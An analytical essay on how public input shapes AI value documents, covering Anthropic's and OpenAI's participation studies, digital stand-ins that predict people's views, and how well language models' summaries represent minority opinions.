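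The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, a difference that Anthropic calls clear but small. Both models answered survey questions more like liberals than conservatives. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution, so the experiment showed that public input can change a model, but not that the model does what the public asked.

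### How Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors. In its announcement, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for input, but doesn't mention a public consultation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the acknowledgements name fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

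In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), law professor Gilad Abiri objects that Anthropic ran an experiment showing that public input was feasible, then published a constitution that doesn't mention the experiment. He praises the company for explaining its values openly but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. His claim that the company ignored the evidence is weaker, because the writers could have learned from the experiment without mentioning it.

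Repeating the experiment would not have answered his objection either, because a thousand Americans with an interest in AI can't authorise rules for people in the dozens of countries where Claude operates. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) cites a more general criticism by Schuster and Kilov, who argue that every current proposal for democratic control of AI's values relies on procedures that aren't democratic.

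### From 1,200 people to 41

In the Camden trial, Demos put a question about social care to residents through an open invitation, then randomly selected 41 of those who answered to take part in online sessions. Anyone who missed or ignored the question therefore had no chance of being selected. A draw like this can balance age or ethnicity, but people with experience of social care were probably more likely to respond in the first place.

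Once the wider public had commented on their ideas, the 41 were due to meet again and reach final conclusions. Many residents could contribute ideas, but only the 41 could help decide what to make of them. This resembles Miller's distinction between a right to be consulted and a right to take part in the decision.

A random draw of so few people can easily miss a small minority. If a group makes up 5% of those in the lottery, a simple draw of 41 people has about a 12% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for a group, but only if they have asked who belongs to it.

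People can also attend a discussion without being heard. Demos tried some discussions without a human facilitator, using software to prompt people who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions. However, one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous.

### Stand-ins that write a participant's criticism

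Deliberation takes hours of each person's time, which is one reason the final groups are small. Digital stand-ins could save some of that time by answering further questions for people who have already taken part. A more ambitious proposal is to use stand-ins to answer for people who never took part.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for people at one step of the Habermas Machine. Their data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. A stand-in received the question, one person's opinion and the mediator's draft statement, and wrote a critique that person might have written. The researchers tested the stand-ins on 462 people whose writing they had kept out of the training data.

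One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The larger of two models trained to stand in for participants made almost the same point. The smaller one agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances, so anyone reading only that critique would have thought the participant was satisfied.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a stand-in should be judged by whether the final statement suits the person as well as it would have if they had written the critique themselves, even if the stand-in doesn't reproduce their words. By this measure, when trained stand-ins replaced everyone in a group, the revised statements suited the members as well, or nearly as well. Untrained models did noticeably worse. But the researchers used another model to estimate how much people would agree with each statement, and they acknowledge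 that asking the people would be the firmest test.

Judging a stand-in by the final statement is also unreliable when the mediator neglects minorities. In a second test, a larger language model compared the revised statements with those based on people's real critiques. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, the results were about the same whether a trained or an untrained model had written the replacement. They thought this was probably because of the mediator, which they had seen disregard critiques that differ from the rest. Suppose the carer in a group of five would have objected to the congestion charge, but her stand-in approves of it. If the mediator would have ignored her objection anyway, the final statement is the same and the stand-in gets a perfect score.

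Jarrett and colleagues intend their stand-ins to be used in simulations, where organisers could try out a procedure before using it with real people. They say they are not proposing to replace human accountability in decisions.

### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero et al., 2026) used a larger set of policies, 67 in all, from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. During the election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of these policies. The researchers trained models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. For each person in the test, a model received a description that included age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and predicted which policy that person had picked.

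The best model was correct about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a simple rule that people on the left choose Lula's policies and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a college education. The gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group. Some models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

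Gudiño-Rosero then tested whether predictions could improve an estimate of what the whole group wanted. The researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people chose it. They compared the win rates in a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, with those among all 267. The squared correlation between the two was about 30%. When they trained a model on the sample and added its predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, the figure rose to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

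That is a large improvement for very small samples, but squared correlation can be high even when the estimates are wrong. If three policies have true win rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% give a squared correlation of 100%, although they make opinion look far more evenly divided than it is.

A total can also be right when many individual predictions are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support the charge and 40 oppose it. A model that misclassifies 20 supporters as opponents and 20 opponents as supporters still predicts 60% support, even though it misrepresents 40 people. That might be accurate enough for estimating public opinion, but not for casting votes on residents' behalf.

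In this study, "the population" means the 267 volunteers, not the Brazilian public, as Gudiño-Rosero makes clear. The stand-ins helped recover the views of that existing pool. If the volunteers had differed from other Brazilians of the same age, education and politics, the predictions would have reproduced the difference. Predictions also improved more when the model had some of the person's own earlier choices, which nobody has for people who never took part.

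### The same choice in different words

Rewording a question might change a stand-in's answer, just as swapping two options can. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a choice between two options, 20 times in each of two wordings. Anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses option B dies unless enough others choose it too. One wording stated plainly that choosing A means survival and that choosing B could mean death. The other stressed that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The outcomes are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover.

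The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The effect varied a good deal between developers. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

This was a survival game, not a policy question, and the models weren't standing in for anyone, so the figures don't measure how often a stand-in would misrepresent a resident. Real people also respond to wording, so a faithful stand-in should change its answer when, and only when, the person it represents would. The council could check this by putting two versions of a question to a few hundred residents and their stand-ins, then comparing how much each group's answers change.

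The check matters more when one model stands in for everyone. If 1,000 stand-ins behaved like the models in the experiment, 43 would choose B under one wording and 688 under the other. An organiser could report either figure as the view of 1,000 people without speaking to any of them.

### A correct prediction is not consent

Even if a stand-in always predicted correctly what a person would say today, it would not have the authority to say it for them. A woman may know exactly how her husband will vote, but she isn't allowed to cast his ballot. If he takes part himself, he can abstain, attach a condition, bargain, or change his mind after hearing someone else's story.

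People can also authorise a stand-in that does not always represent them accurately. Voters elect representatives who sometimes act against their wishes, and can remove them at the next election. A resident could likewise agree to let an imperfect model stand in for her, provided that she knew what it was for and could see its answers, overrule them and withdraw. She might let it reduce 1,000 drafts to ten but keep the final vote for herself. Gudiño-Rosero imagines a system in which each citizen controls a personal agent, but concludes that language models are not ready for full use in it.

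Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey in which a quarter of 2,576 respondents in eight European countries favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Voters have been less keen in practice. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate who promised an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018, but a similar campaign in 2022 won only 516. These cases concern AI in government, not personal stand-ins, and in any case one person's willingness to have a stand-in can't authorise one for somebody else.

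The council could still use predictions to look for interests it had overlooked. If a model predicts that shift workers would object to the charge, officials can ask some of them. But the council should not count predicted answers as endorsements. If 200 residents rated a group statement and a model predicted the ratings of another 800, the council should publish the two results separately instead of announcing that 1,000 residents support the statement.

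Some people can't authorise anyone to speak for them. Arrhenius mentions future generations, whom proxies might represent, and young children are in a similar position. The council could appoint a children's doctor to speak for the pupils who walk to school beside the busiest roads. The doctor might use a model to gather evidence, but would have to defend the case in public and answer for any mistakes.

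## What the organiser decides before and after people are asked

An organiser who recruits the right people and asks them directly still decides what they respond to and what happens to their answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has documented both kinds of decision in an exercise on its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its AI models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the results of a study that also had about 1,000 participants.

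The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which were messages a user might send to a chatbot, and ranked four possible answers to each. They also explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's staff or its models made the other main decisions.

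| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which prompts to use | OpenAI's researchers |
| Which answers people could rank | Language models, on the researchers' instructions |
| What the existing Spec implied about those answers | A language model |
| Which disagreements called for new wording | A researcher or a language model, depending on the method |
| Which proposals to adopt | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

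### Choosing the questions and the answers

OpenAI's researchers selected prompts related to the Model Spec instead of asking participants to comment on the Spec itself, so that they could compare people's reasoning about particular examples with the company's principles. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data by OpenAI researchers, lists a dozen principles behind the prompts, all from the Spec, such as upholding fairness, expressing uncertainty and not responding with erotica. A participant who thought OpenAI had overlooked something could raise it only while responding to a particular prompt, and the researchers later removed criteria that were largely irrelevant to the prompt.

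Language models wrote the answers. According to the August account, three represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied a fourth. Hitzig and colleagues describe the process a little differently, saying that a model listed points of view on the ideal answer, a model wrote answers to suit them, and the researchers drew four at random.

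Participants could rank only what a model had written. Suppose someone wants a one-sentence reply to a question about an election, but all four answers run to several paragraphs. She ranks the shortest first, and this is recorded as a preference for it over the other three. She could add "keep it short" as her own criterion, but no other participant would see or rate it.

### How a model interpreted the Spec

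To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, the researchers had a language model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same four answers under the Spec's rules. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, as the later CoVal results do, random rankings would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

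The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the rules leave room for different rankings, and that the Ranker had already learned from data about human preferences. A model trained on what people like might agree with them to some extent without reading the Spec. One test would be to run the Ranker with no Spec, or with a deliberately altered one, and measure how far agreement fell.

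### From rankings to proposals

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the rankings and comments, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that made the Ranker agree with participants more often. In the other, a researcher reviewed the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' comments supported, contradicted or didn't address each one.

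In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. However, reading responses by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

The automated test was partly circular, because wording passed if it moved the Ranker closer to participants. OpenAI notes that using a different model as the Ranker could produce different results. The researchers also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so a question that divided them evenly was unlikely to lead to a proposal, however strongly they felt about it.

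OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals alongside safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical questions such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. Baum's three decisions, on standing, measurement and aggregation, determine what an organiser learns from the public, but OpenAI's reviewers could disregard the result.

### What happened to three proposals

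One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The new rule allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign.

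Many participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments for the other side, not ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could obtain tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who ranked four answers to the father's message could easily miss that risk because a single conversation doesn't reveal it.

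OpenAI's usage policies also limit what the change to the Spec can achieve. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that these policies prohibit campaign messages at scale, and individually tailored ones even if a person checks each message before it goes out. Even if the reviewers had accepted tailored persuasion, campaigns could not have used it unless those policies changed.

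The third proposal, which a large share of participants supported, was to allow erotica for consenting adults. In August 2025, OpenAI deferred it for more research and product work. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow it, and defended the decision by saying the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). The company's own council of advisers on well-being unanimously objected in January 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, but OpenAI pressed ahead. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The feature still had no launch date in September,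 according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI deferred the proposal, revived it and dropped it within seven months, while the survey result stayed the same. Participants hadn't considered some reasons for caution. Hindustan Times reports that the system for estimating users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Participants might have changed their minds if they had known this, but the study asked them to judge answers one prompt at a time, without weighing erotica against children's safety.

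### A second round that asked something else

OpenAI did not ask participants to review the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what participants meant, and that the only way to be sure would be to ask them about each change and its likely effects.

A second round was feasible, because 685 of the original participants came back for a follow-up study. Hitzig and colleagues gave them prompts they had already seen and asked them to rank one of the original answers against two new ones. These participants could also have compared the old and new wording of the rule on political content and said whether the new wording captured their view. They could have read the reviewers' reasons for rejecting tailored persuasion and said whether those reasons were convincing.

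### Condensing fifteen criteria into four

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released the participants' criteria as a dataset called CoVal. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate others themselves. The researchers used language models to remove four kinds of criteria:

- ones that didn't follow the instructions, such as "I like this"
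- ones that were too subjective or contradicted themselves, such as asking for a neutral answer that takes a side
- ones that were unclear
- ones that had little to do with the prompt.

This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The full version of CoVal keeps all the criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including ones that conflict. The core version keeps at most four per prompt. To produce it, language models, with human review, reworded every criterion as something to do, merged overlapping criteria, and selected the compatible ones with the highest average ratings.

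One prompt was about whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. The full version has 13 criteria for a good answer, condensed to four in the core version.

| Criteria in the full version | Closest match in the core version |
|---|---|
| Four that ask for data, studies or examples of places that have tried it | Cite evidence from pilots and academic studies, including relevant results from abroad |
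| Give both sides so that users can decide; set out the positives and negatives in order to reach a conclusion; avoid a one-sided stance | Present the pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion |
| Don't hint that poorer people are lazy | The same |
| Take seriously the risk that people will work less; consider a payment that prevents hunger but leaves a reason to find work | Discuss incentives to work, including how a subsistence-level payment can preserve them |
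| Stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | None |
| Leave out moral and policy matters unrelated to the economy | None |
| Explain how and why the idea arose | None |

Merging the four requests for evidence loses little. The second and fifth rows matter more, because they concern whether the model may reach a conclusion. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should reach a conclusion, and under another it could take a side if the evidence was overwhelming. In the core version, users always draw their own conclusions. This drops the condition about overwhelming evidence, much as an agree/disagree button drops the shopkeeper's condition about deliveries before seven.

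Even the full list, as the researchers present it, hides some disagreement, because it marks each criterion with a plus or a minus according to its average rating. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion about taking a one-sided stance, ten at −5 and six at +5. The average is −1.25, so the list shows a minus, although more than a third of them want the model to take a side. The dataset includes the ratings, so other researchers can recover the split.

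Requiring the criteria to be compatible can also remove a subject altogether. A second prompt was about the economic advantages in rural Senegal of polygyny, in which a man has several wives. The criteria included both giving the relevant Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. Participants had disagreed about religion, and the core version includes neither criterion. It does include a request for simple analogies, which nobody is likely to object to.

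Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" in the pool. A third prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs were. One of the four core criteria rewards an answer for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but the parent may not, and the core version doesn't record whether any participants disagreed. Because the criterion is written in plain words, anyone who uses CoVal can see, challenge or remove it. A ranking of answers alone would reveal much less about participants' reasons.

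The researchers also combined the criteria into scores, and the ready-made ones had an advantage. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A participant's own criterion, which nobody else rated, can reach 10 only if she gives it the maximum rating of 10.

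The core version predicted people's preferences as well as the full one. In the follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 new participants, ranked three answers to some of the prompts: the one the original participants had liked best and two rewrites of it. Scores from the core version matched the crowd's average ranking on 76% of pairs of answers, compared with 75% for the full version. This is good evidence that condensing preserved the general preference, but weaker evidence that it preserved minority preferences, because criteria that only a few people care about barely affect an average. Both versions matched individual people's choices only a little over 60% of the time.

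### Why OpenAI keeps the final decision

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Public feedback influences the revisions, as do new products, changes to safety policy and problems that staff find in testing.

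The company gives a good reason for writing the rules down. Greater intelligence doesn't determine how a model should weigh one value against another. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, that weighing would be left to the model, and people would have no specific rule to dispute. A published rule also lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or what the company intended.

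Publishing rules makes them easier to criticise, but it doesn't give critics a vote on them. OpenAI's main argument for keeping the power to decide is that the study's participants gave their individual preferences on particular prompts, without necessarily considering the wider effects on society. OpenAI concludes that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input. Public input is also less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which users and developers can't override, than the defaults, which they can.

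These are reasons not to copy survey results straight into the Spec. They are weaker reasons for leaving the decision to OpenAI's staff, because the company could give participants the missing information and ask them again. Staff also have their own interests in the outcome, and one of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. But staff know what the company's models can do and, unlike survey participants, will have to answer for any harm.

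Anthropic also keeps the final decision on Claude's constitution. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of its outside reviewers, notes that the company has openly acknowledged that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

### The critique of Democratic Inputs

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and try out ways for the public to help govern AI. One team developed generative social choice. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied OpenAI's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from members of six teams.

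Moats and Ganguly argue that the call had settled much of the design in advance. It required online processes with at least 500 people and described a hypothetical system based on Polis. Almost all the teams then built variations on Polis. Moats and Ganguly identify six assumptions that most of the projects shared: that participation must work at a large scale, concern a single general-purpose model, take the same form for everyone, produce abstract principles, end in consensus, and involve a statistically representative group.

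The 2025 study avoided one of these assumptions because participants judged particular answers instead of writing principles. A team called Case Law for AI had tried something similar in 2023. But OpenAI then converted the 2025 judgements into general rules, and it still looked for shared preferences about a single set of defaults.

Moats and Ganguly's informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions, shows what such a design can miss. The researchers expected the teachers to complain that the examples were too Western, and asked them about a sentence featuring a fox. The teachers weren't bothered, but one worried that if schools across the country used the same tool, students would learn to predict the questions. This was one small group, but the teachers were able to raise a problem that the researchers hadn't anticipated. OpenAI's participants had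 less opportunity to do so because they responded to prompts drawn from the company's own principles.

A second objection concerns power. Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox has argued that an exercise with nothing at stake is merely "market research", and Moats and Ganguly agree that participation should bind the organiser in some way. The 2025 study did lead to changes in the Spec, but market research changes products too, and in both cases the company can ignore any result it dislikes. The teams told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI had let them work as they wished, though many also had the impression that it wasn't very interested in their findings.

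### A council of citizens

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Companies could refuse, but few would want to lose the government's business. Frazier expects many private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

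In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, a technology policy specialist at Georgetown University and IBM, welcomes the idea as a possible move from public input towards public oversight. Rose wants the public to define values and priorities, and experts to put them into practice. The CoVal lists show why that division is hard to maintain. What looked like technical editing settled a question of values, which was whether a model should stay neutral or report a conclusion that the evidence supports.

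Somebody would also have to design the council. In Frazier's plan, AI experts in government and industry would prepare the briefing, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would play a central role. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The first council would choose from these but not draft its own. The centre would also analyse the proposed constitutions and recommend a review when AI capabilities changed.

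Its members would have far more time and authority than the participants in OpenAI's study, but they too would choose among options written by other people. If the briefing presented every risk from the industry's point of view, or all the proposed constitutions let companies settle the same question for themselves, even a perfectly representative council could produce the result the industry wanted. The voting rule would also matter. Suppose 60 members favour texts from the large companies and 40 favour one from the public. If each member votes for three texts, the 60 can fill all three places, whereas a proportional rule would give one to the 40.

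*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would avoid one weakness of Frazier's plan, in which a group of Americans could influence models used worldwide. But somebody would still have to convene and pay for the assembly, and its decisions would have little effect unless governments or companies agreed to follow them. Frazier's council, by contrast, would have leverage through federal contracts because a government would have created it.

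A founder has to write the first rules but can let members change them. A council could be allowed to call its own witnesses, commission a new constitution, reject every proposed text and change the voting rule for its successors. OpenAI could give a panel of its participants similar but more limited powers by letting them add prompts before a study begins and committing to respond publicly when it rejects one of their proposals.

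## Which opinions a model's summary leaves out

An organiser can respond to a participant's proposal only if it reaches someone who can accept or reject it. If each of the city's 1,000 participants writes 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, the council has 65,000 words to read. A 300-word summary is less than 1/200 of that length, so the model writing it must leave out some opinions and merge others.

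Suppose the summary reads "Residents support the charge if the money pays for better buses, though some worry about the cost." That may be accurate, but it leaves out the strong objections of 100 carers who need to drive into the centre at short notice. A councillor who sees only the summary can't tell whether the carers raised no objections or the model omitted them. She may conclude that nobody is strongly opposed, which is one of the four meanings of consensus.

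Summaries that leave out dissent "project a consensus that does not exist", according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that for about 40% of the films it studied, critics openly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. A model summarising the reviews reads the dissenting ones, but it can leave them out when it reconciles the critics' views into a single account.

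*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) tested nine models on reviews, social media posts and transcripts, and found that both the models' summaries and those written by people scored poorly on how well they represented different groups.

### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well models summarise opinions on public questions. They released the study in October 2025 and later revised it. They built its dataset, DeliberationBank, in three stages:

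1. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in all. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how to improve the tipping system.
2. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.
3. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question, rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second one.

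They judged each summary on representativeness (how far it reflected their own view), informativeness, neutrality, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgements, and used it to score summaries by 18 models. The judge takes one opinion at a time and predicts how the person who wrote it would rate the summary. Its scores run from 0 to 1, but a rating of 1 out of 5 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, which leaves room for the comparisons. The best overall average was 0.62, or about 4 out of 5, for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The worst was 0.55, or 3.4 out of 5, for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers have released much stronger models since.

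Average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of larger sets. But a steady average could also hide omissions. If 199 of 200 extra participants repeat points that others have made, leaving out the other participant's new point will barely change the average.

Zhu and colleagues' paper is unclear about the effect of input order. The abstract still warns that the order of the opinions biases the summaries, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the paper for this claim, but the test in the revised version found no consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and compared the scores of opinions at different positions. Neither early nor late opinions did reliably better.

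The instructions to the models called for "an overall summary", with any statistics given as percentages, and did not mention rare or dissenting views. The results therefore show what these models do by default. A council that asked for every objection might get a different summary.

### Two definitions of a minority opinion

To find out whether summaries serve some people worse than others, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways.

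For the first definition, the researchers asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who answered yes as the minority.

The second relied on the text. As in the Habermas Machine study, a model converted each opinion into numbers that reflect its meaning. The researchers sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic, then looked within each group for opinions that had few others nearby. They used a measure called the local outlier factor:

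LOF = average density around the opinion's neighbours ÷ density around the opinion itself

An opinion's density is the inverse of its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours, with an adjustment for very close ones. The factor is the neighbours' average density divided by the opinion's own. If an opinion lies 4 units from its neighbours on average, and they lie 2 units from theirs, the densities are 0.25 and 0.5 and the factor is 2. On tariffs, the 10% of opinions in each stance group with the highest factors counted as the minority.

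Under both definitions, the judge generally gave minority opinions lower representativeness scores. The last column of the table shows the gap converted back to the five-point scale.

| Minority | Question | Gap in score | Gap in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Tariffs | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-reported | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
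| Outliers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Outliers | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Outliers | All ten original questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random groups of the same size | All ten original questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The random groups show that the gap doesn't come from comparing a small group with a large one. Most of the gaps are modest, though, at about a quarter of a point out of 5.

The two definitions picked out mostly different people, and of everyone in either minority, fewer than 10% were in both. Two unrelated groups that each made up a tenth of the pool would overlap by about 5% on this measure, so feeling unusual had little to do with writing something unusual. One person who felt in the minority wrote only that more data was needed on tariffs, as many others did. Another person made the rare argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not consider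 this view unusual.

Neither definition depends only on how many people hold a view. Suppose 300 of the city's 1,000 participants oppose the charge because of its cost. Most would not be outliers, because their opinions are similar, and many might assume that most of the country agrees with them. DeliberationBank therefore provides little evidence on whether models neglect the smaller side in a two-sided dispute. On average, the Habermas Machine's first drafts weighted that side roughly in proportion to its size.

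### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge predicted every score used to calculate the gaps. Nobody asked people in either minority to rate the summaries, so the finding depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Zhu and colleagues trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, because general-purpose models were poor at judging summaries. When these models judged the same summaries as people, under the same guidelines, the correlation with people's judgements never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Averaged over the four dimensions, the best general-purpose model reached about 0.20, compared with about 0.48 for DeliberationJudge. On representativeness alone, GPT-5 improved to 0.42 after seeing five worked examples, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge.

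A correlation of 0.50 means the judge's predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. The judge was also only moderately good at ranking models. Its ranking of five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking from people's ratings, and a random ranking would match at least that well about one time in six.

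Random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of opinions, but consistent errors don't. If the judge gave hesitant opinions low scores whatever the summary contained, people who felt in the minority would show a gap even if the summaries covered everything they wrote, because they often wrote hesitantly. The judge may also misjudge outliers, because it has seen few opinions like theirs. The random groups can't rule out either problem, since their members are no more hesitant or unusual than anyone else. The same judge scored all 18 models, so its errors could also explain why the gap for outliers is similar across them (0.031 to 0.040), which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is universal.

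A model's predictions could also make a real gap look smaller than it is, because a model trained to minimise its errors tends to keep its predictions close to the average.

Researchers could test this more directly with existing data. The 4,500 people in the third stage each both wrote an opinion and rated a summary, so researchers could find the outliers among them and compare their ratings with everyone else's. A still better test would show the summaries to the people whose opinions went into them. Summaries probably suit people with unusual views somewhat less well, but the size of the difference will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test.

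The judge is also less reliable on new subjects. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on banning phones in schools and on flexible working, its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell to 0.20. This doesn't directly weaken the results on tariffs and AI, because both questions were among the ten used to train the judge. But the council couldn't rely on it to check a summary about the congestion charge without first collecting ratings on that subject.

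### Rare themes in a government tool

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built a separate step for rare views into their Consultation Analysis Tool. Google's Gemini models read the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and propose themes. Further model calls merge duplicate themes. Alongside the main themes, the tool lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and edit both lists. Several models then check each response against the edited lists and assign a theme only if most of them find it in the response.

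According to the department's December 2025 evaluation, officials who used the tool on 32 consultation questions finished with 480 main themes and 749 rare ones. The tool had proposed about 90% of each, but the officials had started from its lists. On its own, the tool found about three quarters of the themes that human analysts found overall, and only 57% on one question.

Any theme missing at this stage will also be missing from the final results, because the models can assign responses only to themes on the list. The breadth of each theme also affects what the summary leaves out. Some officials struggled to decide whether to have one theme for accessible travel or a separate theme for each kind of transport. A single theme would count a wheelchair user's complaint about trains but not show what the complaint was.

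Officials read a sample of responses to catch the main themes, which the department assumes appear in at least 5% of responses. In its example of a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, officials should start by reading 120. Their chance of missing a particular theme is then about 0.2% if it appears in 5% of responses, about 30% if it appears in 1%, and about 78% if only ten people raised it. Whether rare points are found therefore depends mainly on the model. Officials can also delete any theme they consider unimportant for policy, so the minister may not see a rare objection even if it was on the list.

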